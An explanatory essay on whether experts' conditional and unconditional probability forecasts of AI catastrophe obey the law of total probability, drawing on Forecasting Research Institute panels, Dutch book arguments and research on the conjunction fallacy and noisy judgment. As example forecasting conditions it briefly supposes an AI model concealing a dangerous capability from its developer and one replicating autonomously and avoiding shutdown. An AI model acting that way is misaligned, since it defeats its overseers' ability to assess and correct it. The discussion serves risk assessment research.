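# Incoherence and bias in experts' conditional probability judgments about AI risk

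## What a conditional AI risk question asks and which rules bind the answers

Many researchers who study advanced AI ask experts how likely it is to cause human extinction by 2100, or how likely a human-caused epidemic is in a particular year. Nobody can calculate these probabilities from the frequency of past AI catastrophes, so the answers are judgments. Researchers often probe them by also asking how likely some earlier warning sign is, and how likely the catastrophe is if that sign appears. The rules of probability limit which combinations of answers are consistent, and an expert whose answers violate those rules is *incoherent*. An expert can also satisfy every rule and still give answers that shift with something irrelevant, such as a number printed earlier in the questionnaire. A systematic shift of that kind is a *bias*.

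### From an evaluation result to a risk estimate

AI developers run evaluations to test what a model can do, such as solve a hacking exercise or troubleshoot a virology experiment. A regulator wants to know the chance of an attack or an epidemic, which a test score does not provide. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, is that benchmarks (standardized sets of test tasks) nearly always miss real-world complexities, so even a top score leaves the effect on biological risk unclear. Experts also disagree about how seriously to take the people who might misuse a model, especially lone attackers. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to link capabilities to risk using historical cases, base rates from comparable events and expert judgment.

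Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had large language models (LLMs), a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial measured novices' skill in mid-2025 but did not estimate the probability of an outbreak. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a strong record of accuracy on short-range questions) for that probability. Among other things, they asked participants to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others. Supposing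 that result, the median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Cybersecurity researchers have used the same technique. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), they showed experts the hardest task that a hypothetical LLM could solve on a hacking benchmark, then asked how likely a criminal group with that LLM would be to develop and deploy malware successfully. Repeating the question with harder tasks produces a curve relating benchmark performance to probability. Each estimate requires two steps, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The expert must first infer what broader capabilities the solved task implies, then judge which of those would help an attacker past existing obstacles.

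Asking in advance is also useful for Bayesian methods, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends. In these methods, an expert's judgment is the starting estimate (the prior), and a new evaluation result revises it (to the posterior). A conditional answer is a posterior that the expert states before the result arrives. Demand for such numbers is growing. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risk by "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an obstacle in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

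### Terms and rules

The *outcome*, U, is the event whose risk is in question, such as an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The *condition*, C, is an earlier event that the expert supposes will happen, such as an evaluation finding dangerous autonomy in a model by 2030. The *unconditional forecast*, P(U), is the expert's probability of the outcome without supposing anything. The *conditional forecast*, P(U|C), is the expert's probability of the outcome supposing that the condition occurs. P(U|C) concerns only the futures in which C happens, so an expert can give a high P(U|C) while thinking C very unlikely.

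The simplest rule, the complement rule, is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one. If P(C) is 20%, P(not-C) is 80%. The rule also holds when both probabilities are conditional on the same event, so P(U|C) and P(not-U|C) sum to one. P(U|C) and P(U|not-C) need not sum to any particular value, because they describe different sets of futures.

The probability of a conjunction, that C and U both happen, is P(C) × P(U|C), and it cannot exceed P(C) or P(U). A long argument needs very high confidence in each part to support high confidence in the whole. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The fragment had seven independent components that all had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in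 each.

The *law of total probability* joins the conditional and unconditional forecasts. Every future contains C or lacks it, so the outcome's total probability is what it contributes in each case:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not-C) × P(U|not-C)

P(U) is therefore a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts and must lie between them. If finding dangerous autonomy would raise an expert's estimate, then not finding it must lower her estimate at least a little, unless she is already certain whether it will be found.

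### A worked example

Suppose an expert gives three answers: P(U) = 10%, P(C) = 20% and P(U|C) = 30%. Nobody has asked her for P(U|not-C), but the law of total probability leaves only one value for it, the *implied complement*:

P(U|not-C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / P(not-C) = (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.05

In a thousand imagined futures, the catastrophe happens in 100. The evaluation finds dangerous autonomy in 200, and 30% of those, or 60, end in catastrophe. That leaves 40 catastrophes among the other 800 futures, which is 5%. Her estimate would therefore rise from 10% to 30% if the evaluation found dangerous autonomy and fall to 5% if it didn't.

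If she instead says 60% for P(U|C) and changes nothing else, 120 of the 200 futures with the bad result end in catastrophe, though she allowed for only 100 catastrophes in all. The other 800 futures would have to contain −20 catastrophes, which makes the implied complement −2.5%, so no answer to the unasked question could make her estimates consistent.

The arithmetic does not show which answer is wrong. She could restore coherence by lowering P(U|C) to 50%, cutting P(C) to just under 17%, or raising P(U) to 12%. But any one of these changes alone would leave an implied complement of about zero. Hardly anyone believes that a catastrophe practically cannot happen unless the evaluation finds dangerous autonomy first. If she thinks the risk without the finding is 5%, and stands by her 20% for P(C) and 60% for P(U|C), her unconditional forecast should be 16%.

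*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) built a version of this test into a survey on AI extinction risk for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panels supply much of the direct evidence on AI forecasters. The survey compared P(U) with P(C) × P(U|C) and prompted respondents to revise their answers if the product was larger than P(U). This catches answers that imply a negative P(U|not-C), but not answers that imply one above 100%, which can happen when C is close to certain. For example, an expert who answers P(C) = 95%, P(U|C) = 5% and P(U) = 10% implies a P(U|not-C) of 105%.

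A mismatch between an expert's answers can also be informative. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, imagines a forecaster who first puts U at 10%, then considers a related event and gives new answers that combine to 13%. To Molly, the mismatch suggests that considering the event changed the forecaster's mind. That is a fair reading when the answers are given in sequence, but anyone using the forecast still has to know which probability the forecaster now holds.

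### Why anyone should want coherent answers

The classic defence of the rules is a betting argument, which Frank Ramsey sketched in a 1926 essay and de Finetti developed in *La prévision* (1937). It treats a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would buy or sell a bet on it. At 10%, she thinks $10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. As Hájek explains in *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti handled conditional probabilities with a bet that is called off, and its price refunded, if the condition fails. If her prices break the rules, someone can assemble a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, each of which she considers fair but which together lose her money whatever happens.

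The expert who said 10%, 20% and 60% is open to one. She pays $12 for a ticket worth $60 if C occurs. She pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if U occurs, with her money back if C does not. And she sells, for $10, a ticket on which she must pay $100 if U occurs. Her net result in dollars is:

| What happens | Bet on C | Bet on U, called off without C | Ticket on U that she sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
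| C and U | +48 | +40 | −90 | −2 |
| C without U | +48 | −60 | +10 | −2 |
| U without C | −12 | 0 | −90 | −102 |
| Neither | −12 | 0 | +10 | −2 |

In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the theorem's converse, that nobody can build such a book from prices that obey the rules. The argument needs the converse because without it, coherent people might be just as exposed to a sure loss.

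The argument is still weak if taken literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and that she would be sure to gain if a bookie took the opposite side of every bet. Bets on human extinction are odder still, because no winner could collect. But these objections don't remove the inconsistency that the losses expose, which is what matters for risk assessment. The expert values a ticket on U at $10 and a ticket on the narrower event "C and U" at $12, though the first pays out whenever the second does. An analyst who built a risk model on her answers would get a different risk depending on which answer he used.

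### Coherent answers can be wrong or biased

A coherent expert can still be wrong. Someone who answers 0.1%, 20% and 0.3% where the first expert said 10%, 20% and 30% is equally coherent, with an implied complement of 0.05%, but the two disagree about the catastrophe by a factor of a hundred. Their coherence doesn't show which of them knows more. In the Active Site survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks and the median virologist expected 40%, but only 5.2% did. Forecasters can miss by that much without breaking any rule of probability. If an expert's answers are incoherent, though, at least one of them has to change.

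For the same reason, checking the arithmetic will miss many biases. An expert whose evidence supports a P(U|C) of 30% might answer 12% because she stays close to the 10% she has just written down, a bias called *anchoring*. Her implied complement is 9.5%, so her answers pass the check. Another expert might give 10% for a catastrophe by 2050 and 10% for one by 2100. No rule forbids this, but it implies that the second half of the century adds no risk, which she may never have considered. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that an expert may also overweight a recent, widely publicized failure. The check may miss this too, because she may exaggerate consistently across all her answers.

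Some biases break a rule of probability when the same person answers twice. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability, so an expert who changes her forecast when only the wording changes is incoherent. But if researchers give each wording to a different group, every expert may be coherent, and researchers can detect the effect only by comparing the groups.

### Learning that C happened and making C happen

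The phrase "if C occurs" can mean at least two things. The expert may estimate how likely U is if she *learns* that C has happened, or how likely U is if someone *brings C about*. The standard conditional probability, P(U|C), matches the first reading. The second is written as P(U|do(C)), and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a separate mathematics of interventions for it, called the do-calculus.

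The readings differ even for an evaluation score. Learning that a model has passed a test of dangerous capability gives us evidence that it is dangerous. But a developer who makes a model pass by training it on the test's answers may not make it any more dangerous.

They differ more for safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. The median fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The natural reading is that someone imposes these measures. But learning that such a law has passed could also be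 evidence of greater danger, because governments may pass it out of fear.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all futures are alarming, and that a screening law passes in 80% of those but in only 20% of the calm ones. The law halves the risk in both, from 20% to 10% in alarming futures and from 2% to 1% in calm ones. Yet the risk is 8.2% among futures with the law and 5.6% among those without it, because the law passes mostly in alarming futures. Since the law passes in half of all futures, the correct unconditional forecast is the average of those two figures, 6.9%. An expert thinking about *imposing* the law would answer 5.5% with it and 11% without it. Those answers are equally correct and far more useful to a legislator, but they average to 8.25%, which doesn't match the unconditional forecast.

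A researcher who applied the law of total probability to the second pair would record the expert as incoherent even though the expert had made no mistake. This is a real risk in this field because questionnaires seldom specify the intended reading. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their conditional questions to causal links, and did not ask in the interviews whether the experts had causes in mind.

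Supposing that something is true can lead to a different probability than learning that it is true. In Hájek's example, you may think it unlikely that you would ever know the CIA was watching you, supposing that it was. But once you *learn* that it is watching you, you know. Similarly, supposing that an AI model conceals a dangerous capability, the chance that its developer knows may be small, but supposing that the developer has learned of the concealment, the chance is one. This problem affects a condition such as "a model has dangerous autonomy", which could be true without anyone knowing. Wording the condition as a public finding, such as "an evaluation finds dangerous autonomy", largely avoids the problem because people learn of the event when it happens.

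## Violations of total probability in AI risk panels

In two studies from 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether individual forecasts of AI catastrophe obeyed the law of total probability. In the better documented study, the researchers discarded about 2% of the sets of answers for failing the test. This low rate is weak evidence that the forecasts were coherent, because the researchers counted failures only after inviting people to correct them, and many answers would have passed whatever number the forecaster had given.

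### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project, held in April and May 2023, with 22 people who disagreed strongly about that risk. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on a forum and met someone from the other camp on a video call every two weeks.

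The outcome was an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median concerned participant initially put the probability at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.1%. To find out which events might bring the two groups closer to agreement, participants and researchers proposed about 250 conditions that could be settled by 2030. The researchers wrote 37 forecasting questions from these and recommended about ten minutes' thought for 33 of them and about an hour for the other four.

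For each question, participants gave P(C) and P(U|C) alongside their current P(U). The researchers calculated P(U|not-C) from these three values instead of asking for it. If the result was negative, they asked the participant to revise. If the participant declined, or the revised answers still implied a negative value, the researchers excluded that set of answers.

The researchers collected 647 sets of three answers, out of a possible 814 if everyone had answered every question. Six sets stayed incoherent. Seven more implied a P(U|not-C) of exactly 0% or 100%, which the rules of probability allow but the researchers found so implausible that they treated it as a mistake. These 13 sets make up the 2%, and the six strictly incoherent ones are 0.9% of the total.

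Four of the 13 excluded answers came from one question, about superforecasters changing their minds on AI risk, and no other question had more than two excluded. At most 22 people answered that question, so at least 18% of its answers were excluded. It also ranked as the most informative question for the skeptics. This is unsurprising because a condition is informative if P(U|C) is far from P(U), and answers far above P(U) are the most likely to break the rule. The overall violation rate can therefore be low even when the rate on the most informative questions is high.

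### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who named events that would change their forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned these events into 75 questions. In July 2023 they asked eight superforecasters 11 of these questions and two popular ones from a forecasting site. The superforecasters were to spend about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts concerned about AI risk each answered three or six of the same 13 questions.

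The two studies are not independent. All eight superforecasters had just taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and the experts came from its list of candidates.

When the survey's automatic check found an incoherent set of answers, it prompted the respondent once. If they were still incoherent when the survey ended, the researchers wrote to ask the respondent for a revision. Respondents could not change their opening P(U), so anyone who realized it was too low could only adjust P(C) or P(U|C) to fit.

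McCaslin and colleagues do not say how often the prompt appeared. They report only that forecasters "often initially struggled" to be coherent, typically by rating "C and U" as more likely than U alone (the conjunction fallacy). The observation is imprecise, but many of the forecasters had spent the spring making forecasts of exactly this kind.

The interviews are harder to check for violations. Interviewers asked for P(U) and P(U|C) but usually not for P(C), which is needed to calculate the implied P(U|not C). The researchers later regretted this omission. Interviewees did have to pick conditions that they thought at least 10% likely, so for the first condition in a tree, a coherent P(U|C) could be at most ten times P(U). One interviewee gave incoherent probabilities for three conditions, which the researchers left out of their averages.

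### How many first answers were wrong

Neither study shows how often people's first answers were incoherent. The six sets in the adversarial collaboration were still incoherent after people were invited to revise them, and Rosenberg and colleagues do not report how many invitations they sent. If half of the people they invited fixed the problem, 12 first answers were incoherent, or about 2% of the sets, and if nine in ten fixed it, 60 were, or 9%.

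The published data don't settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the study's data and code, has one value each of P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) for every person and question, and no column for earlier answers.

Some participants also corrected their own estimates. One skeptic lowered P(U) from 1.5% to 1% to make it consistent with calculations for another question. Another skeptic, while updating a later answer, noticed that a typo had made the original P(U) ten times too small. These corrections didn't require a formal check, and the count of failures doesn't include them.

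Some of the seven sets with an extreme implied complement may also have started out incoherent. If a forecaster learns that P(C) × P(U|C) exceeds P(U) and adjusts one of the numbers just enough to remove the excess, the implied complement becomes exactly zero. It is unknown whether any forecaster did this.

Rosenberg and colleagues consider the 2% "consistent with people who know what they're doing" and who made a few honest mistakes. That fairly describes careful people who had weeks to think and a chance to revise, but it does not apply to a survey that records only each respondent's first answer.

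### Which answers the check can reject

The implied complement has to lie between 0 and 1. Its lower limit sets a ceiling on the conditional forecast:

P(U|C) ≤ P(U) / P(C)

The implied complement exceeds 1 whenever P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C) is larger than P(not-C). Rearranging that gives a floor:

P(U|C) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(U)) / P(C)

The floor matters only if P(U) and P(C) add up to more than 100%. For someone who puts P(U) at 25%, C would have to be more than 75% likely. The ceiling matters only if C is more likely than U, because otherwise it is at least 100%.

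The two camps in the adversarial collaboration had very different ceilings. One question was whether an evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system could replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. The table pairs each camp's median opening P(U) with both its median and its highest P(C) for that question. These pairs are illustrative, since the two numbers in each may come from different people.

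| Camp | P(U) | P(C) | Highest P(U\|C) that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median P(C) | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Concerned, highest P(C) | 25% | 60% | 42% |
| Skeptics, median P(C) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Skeptics, highest P(C) | 0.1% | 25% | 0.4% |

A concerned expert whose other answers match her group's medians can give any value from 0 to 100% for P(U|C) and still be coherent, but a skeptic whose other answers match his group's medians violates the law of total probability if he gives a value above 10%. If he picked a value at random between 0 and 100%, he would violate it 90% of the time.

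The 2% failure rate therefore combines sets that were strictly tested with sets that could not have failed. A more informative rate would divide the failures by the number of sets that could have failed, which are those where P(C) is larger than P(U) or the two sum to more than 1. The archive has the columns needed to count them.

Dividing the ceiling by P(U) shows that a condition can multiply the risk by at most 1/P(C), whatever the initial risk. A condition with a 25% chance can at most quadruple the risk, and one with a 1% chance can raise it at most a hundredfold. Rosenberg and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why the skeptics expected to learn so little by 2030. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%.

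They also remark that even a dart-throwing chimp would be coherent sometimes. How often depends on how its answers are distributed. If the chimp draws P(C), P(U|C) and P(U) independently and uniformly between 0 and 100%, P(U) falls below P(C) × P(U|C) a quarter of the time, because that product averages ½ × ½. By symmetry, the implied P(U|not C) exceeds 1 another quarter of the time, so half of the chimp's sets are coherent. Three quarters would have passed the test in the conditional trees survey, which checked only the ceiling.

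An expert is even surer to pass by repeating P(U) as P(U|C), because the implied P(U|not C) then equals P(U) too. The archive gives the example of a skeptic with the alias Eve, who put the catastrophe at 3% and a set of severe AI-assisted cyberattacks by 2030 at 15%. She again gave the catastrophe 3% when asked to suppose that the attacks had happened. The check does not show whether she judged the attacks irrelevant or simply stayed at her first number.

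Such answers were common. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated a "value of information" for every question, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. It is zero if P(U|C) equals P(U). The concerned group's median was zero for seven of the 37 questions, so on each of those, at least half of the people who answered had, in effect, left their forecast unchanged.

### What the missing branch hides

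Researchers who ask a forecaster for only one of the two conditional probabilities calculate the other from the law of total probability, so they can't use the law to test whether the forecaster believes the calculated value. They can detect an inconsistency only if that value falls below 0 or above 1.

Take a concerned expert who answers 25% for P(U), 25% for P(C) and 60% for P(U|C). Her implied complement is 13.3%, which looks reasonable, and she passes. Now suppose that someone asks her for P(U|not-C) and she says 25%, on the thought that if the evaluator finds nothing, nothing has changed. Her two branches then combine to

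0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 25% = 33.75%

which is almost nine points above the 25% she started with. She has overlooked that no finding would be good news. Or perhaps her 25% was too low all along. With one branch, the researchers would record a coherent expert whose forecast would fall to 13% if the evaluator found nothing, a view that she doesn't hold.

The same slip is harder to see in skeptics' low forecasts. Answers of 0.1%, 1% and 5% imply a forecast of about 0.05% if the condition does not hold. If the respondent would actually say 0.1% for that case, the two conditional forecasts combine to an overall probability of about 0.15%. The mismatch is only a twentieth of a percentage point, but the unconditional forecast should be about 50% higher. Researchers looking for such errors have to compare ratios as well as differences.

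One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration noticed a similar inconsistency without help. This forecaster, who had started at 0.000001%, put the chance of changing that forecast in the next seven years at perhaps 50%, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. But a forecast has to equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts that might replace it, so this one was too low. The forecaster said "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and proposed multiplying it by ten. Checks on P(C) and P(U|C) had not revealed the problem, and they could miss it because a high P(U|C) is compatible with a low P(U|not C), which the forecaster had not been asked to estimate.

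Hidden errors also distort what the studies try to measure. If an expert overstates P(U|C), the implied complement, P(U|not-C), falls by the error times P(C)/P(not-C). This drop is a third of the error when P(C) is 25% and three times the error when P(C) is 75%. When C raises the probability of U, the overstatement widens the gap between the two conditional probabilities, so C looks more informative than the expert thinks it is. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that their best condition would close about 5% of the gap between the camps, and that estimate depends on implied complements they never asked participants for.

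When experts are asked for both branches, hardly anyone's four answers will be exactly consistent. If the concerned expert above had meant 13.3% and rounded it to 15%, her branches would combine to 26.25%. Researchers then have to decide how large a mismatch counts as an error, which they don't have to do for a negative probability.

### Panels that asked for more than one branch

McCaslin and colleagues ran a follow-up survey from February to March 2024, with some further contact in May, that asked about every combination of outcomes for four conditions that had scored well with the superforecasters. There were 16 combinations, such as the first two conditions happening and the other two not. Seven of the eight superforecasters gave a probability for each combination and a forecast of extinction if it occurred. The researchers made sure that each person's 16 probabilities summed to 100%,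 then showed each person the P(U) their answers implied.

Five of the seven forecasters kept their earlier unconditional forecasts. One raised theirs from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not say whether the exercise or the months of AI news in between had caused the changes. If the exercise caused the second change, that forecaster's scenarios added up to about four times the risk they had stated the summer before, and the one-branch check had not detected the inconsistency.

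The panel's combined P(U) rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94%, more than these two changes can explain. The July forecasts of all eight people sum to 2 percentage points and the two revisions add 3.5, so the average for seven people should be at most 0.79%. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers combined the forecasts. They averaged the scenario probabilities across people, averaged the conditional forecasts separately, and then multiplied the averages, which generally does not give the same result as averaging the products.

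Averages can even make a coherent panel look incoherent, so the test has to be applied to each person's answers. One condition in the July survey was that AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030. The eight superforecasters gave it an average probability of 16%, and it multiplied their risk estimates by an average of 13. A condition with a 16% probability can multiply the risk by no more than about six. Most of the average increase came from one person, who gave the condition a 0.5% chance and thought it would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%. That is a hundredfold increase, which is coherent because a condition with a 0.5% probability can multiply the risk by up to 200. The other seven gave the condition an average probability of 18% and on average did not change their forecasts.

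This limits what anyone can conclude from a larger and more recent panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes the May and June 2026 survey, in which panelists forecast the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They gave separate forecasts for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and one in which it is rapid. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

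Asking for both scenarios is better than asking for one, because panelists have to give their own estimate for the low-risk branch. But the summary doesn't report how many answers were incoherent, and it includes no unconditional forecast of the same catastrophe. The published figures are also group medians, which can violate the law of total probability even if every panelist's forecasts satisfy it. And the two scenarios don't cover all possible futures, since LEAP also defines a moderate one.

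The scenario forecasts reported in *Introducing LEAP* also can't be used directly as the weights P(C). The summary says that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, but a reader objected in the comments that this misreported the answers. The underlying question asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each scenario as the best description of events, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who felt certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20% for rapid progress.

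## Random noise and systematic error as causes of incoherence

A forecaster whose answers break the law of total probability may be making a systematic error, one she would repeat if asked again, or her beliefs may be roughly consistent while each number she reports differs a little from what she would say on average. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a count of violations alone, such as the 2% in the adversarial collaboration. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms of both kinds and tested them mostly on students. These mechanisms would produce different patterns of error and require different remedies.

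### The conjunction fallacy

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) contains the most famous demonstration of systematic error. Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken, very bright and, as a student, was deeply concerned with discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this error to *representativeness*, meaning that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

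Expertise did little to prevent incoherent judgments. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. In one case the patient had a blood clot in the lung, which commonly causes shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked having both the rare symptom and a common one as more likely than having the rare symptom.

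The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their geometric mean was 0.47%. Each participant saw only one version, so no individual was incoherent, but adding a plausible cause more than tripled the average estimate. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together, and that the higher conditional probability raises their estimate of the joint one.

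The 2023 AI panels calculated the probability of the conjunction from P(C) and P(U|C) instead of asking for it directly, so a vivid scenario could have inflated it only by affecting those two answers.

### Unpacking an event into parts

A more detailed description of the same event can make it seem more likely. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. The theory treats a judged probability as the support that a description brings to mind, divided by the total support for the event and its alternative.

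Suppose "an AI catastrophe" evokes one unit of support and "no AI catastrophe" evokes nine, which gives a probability of 10%. If a questionnaire's longer wording, "a catastrophe from an AI-designed pathogen, AI-controlled weapons or any other AI cause", doubles the support for catastrophe, the probability rises to 2/11, or 18%. Unpacking "no AI catastrophe" into a list of ways the world might avoid one would lower the probability.

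The theory also predicts that separate estimates for several parts of an event will add up to more than the estimate for the whole, a pattern called *subadditivity*. Estimates for an event and its negation should still sum to 100%, because the two divide all the support between them, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

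Two superforecasters raised their P(U) after McCaslin and colleagues had them divide the future into 16 scenarios. Unpacking may also explain this increase, though AI news from the intervening months could explain it too.

### Answering the inverse question

Another systematic error is to give P(C|U), the probability of the condition supposing the outcome, when the question asks for P(U|C). Bayes' rule connects the two:

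P(C|U) = P(C) × P(U|C) / P(U)

The coherent expert in the first worked example answered 10% for P(U), 20% for P(C) and 30% for P(U|C), which together imply a P(C|U) of 60%. If she gave that number when asked for P(U|C), her answers would be the incoherent set of 10%, 20% and 60%.

The swap won't always violate the law of total probability. If her actual P(U|C) were 20%, the swap would turn it into 40%, which is still below her ceiling of 50%. The swap multiplies the conditional forecast by P(C)/P(U), so it raises the forecast most when the condition is much more likely than the outcome.

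There is some evidence that experts have trouble with these relationships. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) found only a few studies of incoherence in experts. One, a 1982 review of the medical literature on diagnosing breast cancer from X-rays, concluded that physicians misunderstood how conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a positive test given cancer, relate to unconditional ones.

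The swap can't explain every conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis player Björn Borg reached the 1981 Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. The swap would have meant estimating the probability that he reached the final given its result, which nobody would have done. The 2023 panels did not ask AI experts for P(C|U), so their data can't show whether anyone confused the two conditional probabilities.

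### Noise that does not average out

The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". Tversky and Kahneman quoted the remark to disagree with it. Costello and Watts (2012) agreed with Lindley, and showed in *Surprisingly Rational* that random error can produce many of the mistakes thought to be systematic.

In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling episodes and counting those in which the event happened. They have a small chance, d, of misreading each episode, either by counting an event that didn't happen or by missing one that did. Let P be the estimate that a person would give without any misreadings. She correctly counts the event in a share (1−d)P of episodes and wrongly counts it in a share d(1−P). Her average estimate is the sum of these:

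(1 − 2d)P + d

If P(U) = 1% and d = 0.02, then 10 of 1,000 episodes contain the outcome and 990 don't. On average she misses 0.2 of the 10 and wrongly counts 19.8 of the 990, so her average estimate is 29.6 out of 1,000, or 2.96%.

Now suppose a researcher asks her separately for "U and C" and "U and not-C". The true probabilities add up to 1%, but each estimate includes its own false positives, so the two average estimates add up to 4.96% however the 1% is divided. In general, the average estimates for n parts add up to (n−1)d more than the average estimate for the whole. The noise model therefore produces the same pattern as support theory, even if nobody thinks of new ways for the event to happen. If a single question merely describes the event in more detail, support theory predicts a higher answer, but the noise model predicts no change.

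With d fixed at 0.02, the effect depends heavily on how rare the outcome is:

| Probability without noise | Average direct estimate | Average sum of the two parts | Sum divided by direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 11.6% | 13.6% | 1.17 |
| 1% | 2.96% | 4.96% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 2.10% | 4.10% | 1.95 |

The estimates for the parts always add up to two percentage points more than the direct estimate for the whole. This difference hardly matters for a coin toss but nearly doubles the estimate for a very rare catastrophe. The direct estimate is also least accurate for rare outcomes, because almost every episode can produce a false positive and hardly any can produce a miss.

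Noise can also produce conjunction fallacies. If "U and C" has a true probability of 0.6%, its average estimate is 2.58%, only 0.38 points below the average for U. When a person draws on 100 episodes, a single estimate typically strays from its average by about 1.4 points, so the estimate for "U and C" will often be higher than the one for U. In this simple version of the model, that can happen at most half the time, far less often than it did among the physicians. Costello and Watts argue that flaws in the early experiments inflated the rates, and that better controlled experiments usually find rates of 50% or less. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, cite newer experiments to dispute that noise can explain the fallacy.

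### Why conditional questions behave differently

*A model of conditional probability judgment* (Costello and Watts, 2016) extended the theory to conditional questions like those AI panels ask. A person estimating P(U|C) counts how often U happened among the episodes she reads as C. Since she reads every episode as either C or not-C, she counts each episode misread as U only once across the two conditional questions, just as she does when estimating P(U) directly. So on average P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not-C) × P(U|not-C) should equal her direct estimate of P(U), even though noise distorts all four answers.

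Costello and Watts tested this on 60 Dublin undergraduates, who estimated the chances of cold, rainy or icy weather, alone and in combination. The students' estimates for the two conjunctions added up to more than their direct estimate, by an average of 25 percentage points in one half of the sample and 28 in the other. Combining their conditional estimates by the law of total probability gave a result that was, on average, only two points from the direct estimate, below it in one half and above it in the other. The gaps for individual students still varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points.

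If AI experts' errors were random, a panel asked for both branches would give answers that sometimes combined to more than P(U) and sometimes to less, and these gaps would roughly cancel out. If the branches consistently combined to more than P(U), the excess would need another explanation.

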